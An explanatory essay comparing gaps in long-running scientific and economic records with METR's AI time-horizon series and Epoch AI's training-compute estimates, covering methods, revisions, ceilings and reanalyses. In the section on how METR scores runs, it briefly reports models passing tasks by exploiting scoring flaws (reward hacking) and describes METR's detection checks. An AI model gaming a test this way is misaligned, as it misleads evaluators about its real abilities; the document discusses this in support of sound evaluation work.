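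In 1981 the Reagan administration planned to end the Department of Energy's support for carbon dioxide monitoring, but backed off after a congressional hearing and unwelcome press coverage. According to AIP, these disputes were over barely $200,000 a year. Scripps concludes that Keeling found it easier to win favourable reviews from other scientists than to keep his funding as the agencies' priorities changed. It argues that a university programme has some protection because it can seek money from several places. It says the most serious threat came when three agencies coordinated their plans and tried to put all carbon dioxide measurement under the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

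Keeling died in 2005, and his son Ralph took over. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*, a reprint of a *Nature* article from November 2013, reports that the carbon dioxide programme had received about $700,000 a year until the NSF stopped paying three years earlier. Ralph Keeling cut staff and kept it going on about $350,000. A public appeal that July brought in only a few small contributions, and Scripps took the appeal to Twitter in October. AIP says the crowdfunding eventually raised enough to pay salaries until the publicity attracted other funding.

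By then, the end of the Scripps programme would not have ended the Mauna Loa record, because NOAA ran a larger, overlapping network that included its own measurements on the mountain. In Air & Space Magazine's *The Enduring Climate Legacy of Mauna Loa*, Pieter Tans of NOAA says the difference between the two programmes is smaller than the thickness of the line on the plot. Each team could use the other's readings to catch its own errors. NOAA's monitoring director told *Nature* that the agency couldn't simply absorb Keeling's stations because the scientific value of having two networks lay in their independence. Ralph Keeling's record of atmospheric oxygen was at greater risk, because NOAA had no equivalent and the NSF had withdrawn its support in 2009.

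The next interruption came in late November 2022, when Mauna Loa erupted and lava cut the observatory's road and power line. NOAA moved its measurements to Maunakea, another high volcano about 21 miles north, and returned to Mauna Loa in July 2023. The move could have introduced an offset, but both sites sample clean air from above the island's lower atmosphere, and NOAA could calibrate the instruments in the same way. The carbon dioxide readings from those months look unbroken when listed without notes, so anyone using them needs to know that the site changed.

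In 2025 the record faced another political threat when the Trump administration's budget document of 30 June requested no money for NOAA's climate research. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, reported that the Mauna Loa Observatory would lose its funding. In the San Diego Reader's *Keepers of the curve*, Ralph Keeling said that keeping the measurement programme running would cost $2 million. Congress refused to eliminate NOAA's research office and kept its funding, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*.

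The administration tried again in its request for fiscal year 2027, which would cut $1.6 billion from NOAA's $6.2 billion budget and close the research office, moving some of its activities elsewhere in the agency, according to McKenzie, a reporter at the American Institute of Physics. Gerard (2026) reported in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents to fund federal weather* that a November 2026 Senate draft again rejected the closure. The draft is not law, so the office's future still depends on a yearly decision. Forecasters still rely on the series. In its *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2027*, the Met Office expects an unprecedented El Niño to push the annual rise in carbon dioxide towards record levels.

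### Two gaps in satellite records

The satellite record of the Sun's brightness shows what can happen when nobody can establish the offset between two instruments. NASA's first ACRIM (Active Cavity Radiometer Irradiance Monitor) instrument measured the Sun from 1980 to 1989. Its successor was supposed to start while the first was still working, so that scientists could compare them directly. But NASA delayed many shuttle launches after the Challenger accident in 1986, and the second instrument didn't begin work until late 1991, a little over two years after the first stopped.

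Two other satellite instruments measured the Sun during the gap between the two ACRIM records, but one took readings only about every two weeks, and the other had less stable sensitivity. Their readings diverged during the gap. One team used the second instrument's published readings to connect the ACRIM records and found that the Sun had brightened by roughly 0.04% between the quiet periods of 1986 and 1996. Another team concluded that this instrument's sensitivity had changed, corrected for it, and found no significant brightening.

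The absolute readings could not show whether the disputed trend was real, because solar instruments of that generation disagreed by several times its size. Later satellites could not show this either, however accurate they were, because they had not observed the Sun in 1990. Reconstructions based on magnetic features on the Sun's surface mostly support the record without a trend. They are useful evidence, but they depend on a model of how those features affect brightness, and the satellite record was meant to test such models.

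The gap between the two GRACE missions did much less damage. The original GRACE satellites, launched in 2002, orbited the Earth one behind the other while an instrument measured tiny changes in the distance between them. Scientists used these changes to calculate how the planet's gravity varied from month to month, and from that, how much ice Greenland was losing or how much groundwater a region had used. The satellites' last monthly data came from June 2017, as an ageing battery failed. The replacement pair launched in May 2018 and supplied data from June, so 11 months are missing.

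The two missions never overlapped, but this caused less trouble than the gap in the solar record because both pairs of satellites measured the same physical effect with nearly the same technique, and the signal was large. Scientists also compared the ice losses on each side of the gap with independent estimates from snowfall, melting and glacier speed, and found no sign of an important offset for the large ice sheets. Other satellites supplied rough gravity measurements for the missing months, though in less detail than GRACE. The long-term trend therefore survived, but a regional drought or flood that began and ended within those months could be missing from the record.

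### A marine station and a missing month

Marine biologists in Plymouth, England, began sampling a station in the western English Channel in 1903. They measured temperature and salinity, and later added nutrients, plankton and young fish. The work was interrupted during the two world wars and stopped in the late 1980s when the funding ended. Regular sampling resumed about 15 years later.

It was an unlucky time to stop, because marine biologists date a marked change in the plankton of the nearby North Sea to the late 1980s, and the waters around Britain warmed quickly in the 1990s. Other programmes recorded part of what happened in the Channel. A separate team in Plymouth began weekly sampling closer to shore in 1988, and satellites measured sea surface temperature. Thermometer readings from 2002 are also directly comparable with those from 1980, so biologists can work out the overall change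 in many conditions between the two periods. But for species that nobody else was counting, they can't tell whether the change came gradually or within a year or two, which limits what they can infer about its cause.

The United States lost a much shorter stretch of its economic records in 2025. The federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not conduct the October household survey it uses to calculate the unemployment rate. October became the first month without a rate since the series began in 1948. The agency also published no overall consumer price index for the month, because its staff couldn't go back in November to see what shops had charged in October.

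The agency did recover the number of jobs on company payrolls, because employers keep records and could report them late. For each of the three statistics the shutdown interrupted, recovery depended on whether someone outside the agency had kept the evidence. AI evaluators can likewise fill a gap in their records while a developer still offers the old model. Once the model is gone, they can't, just as the agency couldn't go back and collect the prices it had missed.

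The missing prices also affected the months that followed. The agency surveys each rented home in its sample every six months. For the homes due in October, it carried the earlier rents forward as if they had not changed, which made inflation look lower than it was. The distortion was due to last until April 2026, when those homes came up for survey again, so economists had to read half a year of figures with care. Readers who saw only the published index, without the notes on the method, would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

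### Which gaps did lasting harm

| Record | Length of gap | What linked the two sides | Lasting damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon dioxide, 1964 | About 3 months | Same method and reference gases | Negligible for the trend |
| Solar brightness, 1989–1991 | A little over 2 years | Two weaker instruments that disagreed | The trend is still in dispute |
| Earth's gravity, 2017–2018 | 11 months | Same technique, checks against independent estimates | Little for the trend, some monthly detail lost |
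| English Channel, late 1980s to early 2000s | About 15 years | Same station, comparable methods, nearby records | Timing of some biological changes lost |
| US unemployment, October 2025 | 1 month | Same survey | One value lost |

The length of a gap is a poor guide to the damage it does. The gap in the Channel record lasted about seven times as long as the solar one, yet scientists can easily compare temperatures across it. The solar gap was harmful because the trend was smaller than the uncertainty in linking the measurements on either side. If the Sun had brightened by 5% instead of a few hundredths of a percent, either bridging instrument would have been good enough.

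Overlap would probably have prevented the solar dispute, but the other cases show that it isn't always necessary. The GRACE missions had none. For carbon dioxide, an absolute standard served the same purpose as overlap, because anyone with a manometer could re-establish the scale. A parallel record can fill in the missing months as well as supply the offset, but only if it is stable enough. In the solar case, two parallel records caused the dispute, and a third independent instrument might have helped scientists tell which one had drifted.

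These cases are not a fair sample, because historians write about the Keeling Curve's narrow escapes while few people remember a series that ended after six years. By 2013, budget cuts had led NOAA to close ten monitoring sites without a famous appeal to save them. Even a large programme can come close to ending. In June 2026, Hammerschlag reported in *Lawmakers fight to stop the Trump administration's dismantling of a $386M ocean* that the NSF was winding down the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a $386 million network. It had collected physical, chemical, geological and biological data in the Atlantic and Pacific for a decade (Kovac 2026, *Trump administration takes aim at crucial ocean monitoring network*). Two weeks after Hammerschlag's article, Mulkey (2026) reported in *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not* that Congress had rescued it.

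Survivorship bias makes repairs look more common than they are, because a series that nobody resumed has no second half to join to the first. It also makes continuing a series look wiser than it may have been, because nobody celebrates routine measurements that ran for decades and answered no important question. The Scandinavian carbon dioxide network, for example, had many stations and published its results every three months, but another twenty years of the same chemical analyses would have been worth very little. The measurements improved when Swedish researchers abandoned the old method, so a funder in 1956 who wanted to protect the established series would have backed the wrong programme.

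### The time-horizon chart as a Keeling Curve

In *Building technology to drive AI governance* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt argues that public measurements of temperature and carbon dioxide were the foundation of modern climate policy. Steinhardt, who works on AI evaluation at the research organisation Transluce, thinks AI needs metrics that can guide strategy in the same way, and gives METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's figures on training compute as examples. But he notes that carbon dioxide was a natural thing to measure because scientists understood how emissions lead to warming, while the right target for AI is "less obvious".

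The comparison fits the early history of the two charts well. In 1958 few people thought measuring carbon dioxide justified an expensive instrument, and the record became persuasive only because someone had started it before its importance was clear. A short, regular series also changed minds faster than the scattered data before it. Nguyen and Fithian note that the time-horizon chart likewise helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

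The comparison between carbon dioxide records and AI time horizons works less well for the quantity being measured. A carbon dioxide reading of 315 ppm means that 315 of every million molecules in dry air are carbon dioxide, whichever instrument is used. Fithian and his co-author describe a time horizon as a statistical estimate that people can criticise and improve. They formally define it as a property of a model together with a distribution of tasks, so two task suites that give different horizons for the same model may both be right, whereas if two laboratories report different carbon dioxide levels for the same flask of air, at least one has made an error.

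Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's estimates may not quite be time horizons. They calculated a general ability score for each AI system from its successes and failures, without converting the score into human working time. After they shifted and stretched these scores to fit METR's scale, the scores almost matched METR's published horizons, with a correlation of about 0.998. The published horizons were closer to these scores than to the horizons Nguyen and Fithian estimated with their more flexible method. This is encouraging for comparing how capable systems are, but less so for forecasting when AI will complete month-long tasks, because that date depends on the conversion into human time.

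AI evaluators can rerun old models on a new suite, which makes those models a partial equivalent of Keeling's reference gases. Stored models are better in one respect, because the contents of a gas cylinder can slowly change. But evaluators have no equivalent of the manometer, which let Keeling measure the carbon dioxide in a reference gas without an infrared analyser. Nobody can measure a model's time horizon without choosing a set of tasks. Old models can therefore link two suites, but they can't show which suite better measures what people care about.

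A second team would help, as NOAA's did at Mauna Loa, but it would have to choose what to duplicate. Running METR's tasks independently would reveal mistakes in the procedure or the scoring. Building a new suite of tasks to the same specification would cost more, but it would address the more serious doubt, which is whether the results depend on METR's particular tasks.

Carbon dioxide levels and AI time horizons also change at very different speeds. In the three months missing from 1964, carbon dioxide rose by less than 0.1%, and scientists could use its known seasonal cycle and steady growth to estimate roughly what the analyser would have recorded. METR estimated that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a pace that amounts to growth of about 60% in three months. No physical law ties that growth to anything as well measured as the burning of fossil fuels. An evaluator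 who fills such a gap by extending the earlier trend has to assume that the pace stayed the same, but whether it did is often what a forecaster wants to find out.

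## The time-horizon series from 2025 to 2026

METR's log of time-horizon results lists new models on fifteen dates between March 2025 and May 2026, with no gap longer than 72 days. After that, no new point seems to have appeared for 196 days. By then METR had replaced its task suite and corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the best models had reached the limit of what the suite could measure. With so many changes in under two years, readers can see which of the series' numbers stay about the same when the method changes.

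### How METR produces a point

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. If nobody has completed a task, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate.

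The people METR times start each task without background, much like new hires. An engineer who already knew the code would be faster, so METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long expert work takes. This error lengthens every horizon, but it doesn't change the doubling time if it is proportionally the same for short and long tasks.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. Staff adjust the scaffold on a small practice set of tasks, then run the model six times on each task in the main set, with limits on time and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR gives eight runs as typical, so the number has varied.

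A program scores each run as a success or a failure. Models sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, which evaluators call reward hacking. METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide their scores, so the pass rates depend partly on human judgement about what counts as cheating. Staff also check that the model didn't fail just because it ran out of tokens.

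Next, METR fits the logistic curve $p = \sigma(\beta(\log h - \log t))$, choosing the horizon $h$ and the steepness $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and each task in a family of $n$ has a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A family of 16 therefore counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of sixteen times.

The fitted $h$ is the point on the chart. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which comes from the same curve. The odds of success at length $t$ are $(h/t)^\beta$, and an 80% chance means odds of four to one, so

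$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it is a sixteenth. Two parameters can't fit the top and the bottom of the curve separately. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the limits of the measure that improving on tasks a model usually fails can lower its 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

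Finally, METR estimates the uncertainty by drawing task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then drawing tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and fitting the curve again. Repeating this many times gives a range of horizons, which shows how much the result might differ with another set of tasks of the same kind. When two models take the same tasks, much of this variation affects both alike, so overlapping ranges don't mean that the models are equally capable.

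### More long tasks and a faster trend

The original suite of March 2025 had only 14 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. For version 1.1, released in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It generally removed or revised tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or they were easy to cheat on. METR also moved its runs to Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, but this move had a relatively small effect on the results.

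| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| Models with a horizon | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | about 196 days, with the earliest models carried over |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

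The added long tasks made the estimates more precise at first. For Claude Opus 4.5, then the model with the longest measured horizon, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, so it relied mainly on estimated lengths for the tasks that mattered most in measuring the newest models.

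METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Developers no longer offered some of the others, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Others had been far from the frontier at release, so retesting them would hardly have changed the trend.

The two versions give almost exactly the same doubling time for the period since 2019. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because METR had no version 1.1 results for the three earliest models and used their old horizons in both fits. Those models are at the far left of the line, where points have the most influence on its slope.

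For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by a fifth, because older models had lower horizons on the new suite and recent models had higher ones. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for selecting them, and says a better suite is worth the change in what the series measures.

The starting date affects the estimated doubling time more than the choice of suite does. On the old tasks alone, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 when the fit begins in 2024 instead of 2019. Over two years, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 13 at the first rate and about 100 at the second. Both suites show faster growth for later starting dates, so the new tasks did not create the apparent speed-up since 2023. But a later start leaves fewer models to fit, and version 1.1 had only eleven that were state of the art at their release.

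### How an easy task can lengthen the horizon

The mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had made its curves too shallow. This affected its time-horizon estimates, especially those for the best models.

Suppose a model with a 12-hour horizon fails a task that takes a person one minute. With $\beta = 1$, the curve gives that failure a probability of 1 in 721. The fit minimises the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the observed results, and this one failure adds as much to the sum as nine or ten results with a probability of 50%. A flatter curve gives the failure a higher probability. But if it still has to match the model's success rates on tasks of intermediate length, it reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon increases.

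METR demonstrated this by altering the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

The mistake had a similar effect. METR's software subtracted a penalty that grew with $\beta^2$ from the quantity it was maximising, which favoured shallow curves. A shallower curve tends to shorten the 50% horizon of a weak model, which fails most of the suite, and lengthen that of a strong model, which passes most of it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes Joel Becker of METR giving the horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 14 and a half hours, while the corrected estimate is 11 hours and 59 minutes.

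The best choice of curve remained uncertain after the penalty correction. METR tried eleven alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks and simple averages over tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Of the methods METR compared, a logistic curve with one steepness for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, so fitting a separate steepness for each model seems to add more noise than information.

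### Reaching the ceiling

The corrected time horizon for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the times people would need for them are often only guesses. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

A ceiling is harder to see on METR's chart than on a benchmark scored in percentages. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much higher. The scores bunch together, which clearly shows that the test no longer distinguishes models. On METR's chart, the estimates can keep rising after the suite can no longer measure them reliably, and only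 the widening intervals show the problem.

The upper end of the interval depends on how often the model fails long tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the longest in the suite. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. No task in the suite takes more than about 30 hours, so a 66-hour horizon is well beyond anything METR tested.

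A few tasks also had a large effect when METR compared public and private ones. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model may have seen those answers in training. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most models, but it lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which are AI research optimisation problems. On three of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run, while its predecessor had succeeded in 0%, 25% and 50% of runs.

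Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR found the high scores legitimate and noted that Opus 4.6 does well on optimisation problems generally. METR treats the drop mainly as an example of how much a few tasks can matter. That seems reasonable, but if a few tasks matter that much, a developer could raise the highest estimates on the chart by improving a model at one kind of work.

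The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Under the same noise model, the average of four successful attempts with independent errors falls within a factor of about 1.6 in 80% of cases. Expert estimates are less precise, with 80% of them within a factor of four. METR relies on these estimates for 26 of its 31 long tasks, so the errors are largest at the task lengths where the best models' time horizons fall.

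Such noise tends to lengthen the horizons of the best models. METR is more likely to have overestimated the times of the tasks with the longest recorded times, so a model that solves a supposed 20-hour task may really have solved a 10-hour one. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite without noise. It estimates that correcting for the noise would shorten frontier horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

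Errors at the top of the suite have little effect on a long-run trend but a large effect on an estimate of the latest pace. In Lee's rounded figures, the horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Cutting the Opus 4.6 figure by 35% lengthens the doubling time from 4.7 months to 5.1 when measured from GPT-4, and from 3 months to 4.4 when measured from GPT-5.

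Many people saw the Opus 4.6 result as a sign of acceleration because it lay above the earlier trend line. Lee concludes that nobody could tell from these data whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. That conclusion is right for the few months around the model's release, but less clearly right for the longer period since 2023. Both versions of the suite show faster growth in that period than before, and it contains many models well below the ceiling.

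### 196 days without a reliable reading

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and posted the warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The log still had no newer entry in mid-August, and in October Nguyen and Fithian described the chart as ending with Mythos Preview. METR's next update came on 20 November.

How much growth went unrecorded in those 196 days depends on the doubling time. The November update's doubling time of 3.6 months implies 1.8 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 3.5. Version 1.1's doubling time of 131 days implies a factor of 2.8, and its 89-day figure for models since 2024 implies a factor of 4.6. A reader who took the May chart as current in mid-November would have been out of date by at least as much as METR's usual uncertainty in one direction, which is often a factor of two.

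Continuing to run version 1.1 would have extended the series, but the new points would have been less informative about the trend. On a logarithmic scale, the interval for Opus 4.6 is about 1.8 times as wide as the one for GPT-5. If the errors are in proportion, a measurement like the one for Opus 4.6 provides about a third as much information about the trend as one like GPT-5's. Measurements of stronger models would have provided even less. They could have shown which of two models passed more of the remaining tasks, but not how far the horizon had moved.

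The ceiling was probably the main reason for the gap, though METR has not given a reason. In January it had said that it was prioritizing harder evaluations. Limited capacity may also have contributed, because the same staff may be responsible for both running new models through the old suite and building the new suite.

During the gap, people who wanted a current horizon had to infer it from other benchmarks. Naam discusses one estimate of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September at 80% success, derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale for many benchmarks. This estimate depends on the earlier relationship between the index and METR's horizons still holding in a range where METR had no reliable measurements to check it.

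METR can test the summer's models on the November suite and plot them at their release dates, but those results come too late for anyone who had to decide in September.

### The November update

Kinniment and colleagues released METR's update on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, describes two kinds of new task. Some should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others are more open-ended, including judgement tasks on which models did worse. On tasks whose answers a program can check, capabilities continued to grow exponentially.

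The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is 16% shorter than version 1.1's estimate for models since 2023 but still within that estimate's interval of 107 to 161 days. On its face, the update supports continued fast growth but gives little reason to think that growth sped up again in 2026.

Even the small difference might come from the tasks. If the new suite stretched the logarithmic scale by 19%, a true doubling time of 131 days would appear as 110. Long tasks could easily have this effect, because METR can rarely time people on them. If METR's estimates for the newly added lengths were 50% too high relative to those for shorter tasks, a measured 3.5-fold increase over the gap would be a true 2.3-fold increase, and the doubling time over those months would be 5.3 months instead of 3.6. A trend fitted to several years would change much less.

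The type of task also limits what the result shows. Newsroom America notes that developers have used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to make large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The method is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. One would expect such training to produce a fast trend on checkable tasks, and that trend by itself is weak evidence of how quickly models are improving at choosing a research direction.

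### Two reanalyses

Nguyen and Fithian fitted two statistical models in which difficulty for AI can rise unevenly with human time. In the simpler one, the chance $p$ that system $j$ completes a task of length $t$ follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $\alpha_j$ depends on the system's ability, and $f$ is a smooth curve that can rise at different rates but can never fall. METR's approach is the special case in which $f$ is a straight line. All the systems share the same $f$, so it describes the tasks and not any one system. METR had earlier tried flexible curves without success, probably, the two statisticians think, because it fitted a separate one for each model.

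Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty, which can be higher or lower than the task's length suggests. Tasks in the same family can share part of that difference. The model uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate question difficulty and test-taker ability together. It also accounts for how repeated runs of one system on one task tend to give the same result.

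They tested each method by fitting it to four-fifths of the data and predicting the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth in turn. Their models generally predicted the held-out results better than a logistic curve with one steepness for all systems. That curve was a demanding baseline because it had beaten METR's published method on eleven of twelve measures.

Because the fitted $f$ is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, a modest gain in ability can move a system's horizon across most of that range. The flat stretch might explain the rapid growth since 2023, given that GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, within this range.

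Lee's figures suggest that the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes did not cause the later speed-up, though they allow only a rough comparison of three models. From GPT-4 to OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, the horizon grew tenfold to 40 minutes in 21 months, doubling about every 6.3 months. Most of that growth was in the flat stretch. From o1 to GPT-5, the horizon grew to about 3 hours in eight months, doubling every 3.7 months, and all of that growth was above the flat stretch. If horizons exaggerate progress within the flat stretch, ability grew even more slowly before the end of 2024 than the chart suggests, and the later speed-up was sharper.

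The two statisticians don't dispute the exponential growth itself. Their models estimate horizons without release dates, so the fitting could not have imposed a trend over time.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty about the time humans need for each task affects the horizons and the doubling time. METR's calculation treats these task lengths as exactly known, even when they come from one or two successful human attempts or from a guess. Accounting for the uncertainty made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

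The levels were much less stable. People differ in how fast they work. If METR's task lengths were all wrong in the same direction by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. METR's average also ignores failed human attempts, even though a person who gave up after six hours shows that the task can take more than six hours. Counting these attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's correction for noise would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, so it isn't clear whether the published levels are too high or too low.

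ErnestScribbler identified a possible bias that can't be tested with the available data, and has asked METR for the data needed to check it. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, they would have finished the long tasks faster than the people who did the short ones. The long tasks would then look too short, by an amount that grows with task length, and this would change the slope of the trend. For example, suppose the measured horizon rises from 4 minutes to about 4 hours, which is six doublings, but the 4-hour tasks would have taken the people who did the short tasks 8 hours. The true rise is then seven doublings, and the doubling time is a seventh shorter than measured.

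### Which features survive revision

The most robust result is that horizons have grown exponentially, or close to it, with a doubling time measured in months. This result held under the new suite, the corrected fit and the reanalyses. METR also found similar exponential growth outside software, but horizon lengths differ so much between domains that it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

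The exact rate is less certain than ErnestScribbler's 10% might suggest, because that reanalysis varied the human times but not the set of tasks. METR's published estimates of the doubling time for models since 2023 or 2024 range from 89 to 165 days, depending on the suite and the starting date. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 20-fold at the slower rate and about 300-fold at the faster one, so a forecaster can be confident that growth will be large but still very unsure how large.

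An error in the level of the horizons matters less to a forecast. If every horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the forecast date moves by only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days per doubling. The error is more serious when it affects only the newest models, as it does at the task suite's ceiling, because it then looks like a change in the growth rate.

The 80% horizons are less reliable than the 50% horizons. METR found that reasonable changes to the curve could double them, and that uncertainty in task lengths probably makes them too low as well. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are wrong by an order of magnitude. Yet they are often more relevant than the 50% horizons for work where failure has serious consequences, because that work needs a high success rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many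 more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The future shape of the curve is also unsettled. METR compared straight-line, hyperbolic and exponential growth for AI models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. But the essay on trajectories found four reasonable statistical models that fit the version 1.1 data about equally well and give very different forecasts. Reliable readings from mid-2026 might have ruled some of these out, but by then the suite could no longer provide such readings.

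## The record of training compute

A forecaster who had no reliable new time horizon in mid-2026 could still use Epoch AI's record of training compute, which covers models going back decades. Training compute has no ceiling as a measure, and a model can be added to the record without being run. Gaps arise mainly because developers stop publishing how they trained their models.

### Two ways to estimate compute

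Some developers publish the total number of operations. For the others, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. The first counts operations from the size of the model and the amount of data. A model uses each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, in about one multiplication and one addition for every token it reads. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six per parameter per token, so a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens needs about

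$$C \approx 6ND$$

Epoch AI's example is Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model with 70 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which gives $6 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times (2\times10^{12}) = 8.4\times10^{23}$ operations. The token count includes repeated passes through the data. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many newer ones do, the parameter count includes only the ones used.

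The second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and their utilization, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for Llama 2 70B. The chips can perform about $3.12\times10^{14}$ operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed 40% utilization:

$$C \approx 1{,}720{,}320 \times 3{,}600 \times (3.12\times10^{14}) \times 0.40 \approx 7.7\times10^{23}$$

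The two results differ by about 9%. Utilization in large training runs is typically between 30% and 50%, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another, so a guess of 40% is usually off by a third at most. The errors get much larger when the developer doesn't publish the number of chips or the length of the run. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had to work from evidence such as satellite images of a data center in Arizona. It estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, which gives a range of 3.6 million to 16.5 million chip-days.

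Epoch AI grades its training compute estimates by their margin of error at 90% confidence. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. If compute grows fivefold a year, these errors correspond to about 8 months, 17 months and just over two years of growth. The estimate for GPT-4 is graded speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the model's hardware and training time.

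Even errors this large have only a limited effect on the estimate of a long-run trend if they are independent. For example, if thirty models were spread evenly over six years, each with a "likely" estimate and no real scatter around the trend, a true growth rate of 5 times a year would be estimated at between about 3.8 and 6.6 in 95% of cases, according to the formula for the error of a fitted slope.

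### The growth rate and the choice of models

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. An undated summary by Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. In this record, "frontier" refers to the five models with the most training compute at the time of their release, which aren't necessarily the five most capable.

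Epoch AI has changed its definition of a frontier model over the years. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, published in 2024, used the top ten, while an earlier paper used a different rule. Changing the cutoff from ten to five probably matters little, because growth rates in the 2024 analysis were fairly stable at every cutoff from one to twenty. The choice of models and time period matters more. Compute for all notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but much of that growth was language models catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. After they caught up around mid-2020, compute for the ten largest grew by a factor of about 5 a year. Including two Go-playing systems also lowered the estimated growth of frontier models since 2018 from a factor of 4.2 a year to 3.3, because both systems were early and used exceptional amounts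 of compute.

Analysts differ here in which entries they include, and anyone with the database can redo the fit under a different inclusion rule. An evaluator who changed a test years ago can rarely undo the change as easily.

### What wears away

A shortage of money would harm this record less than it harms a series of test results. If Epoch AI stopped work for a year, someone could later add the missing models using whatever their developers had published. Epoch AI based its estimate for ImageGPT, a model from 2020, on one line in a blog post about 2,500 chip-days of training. That line is as useful now as it was then, whether or not anyone can still run the model.

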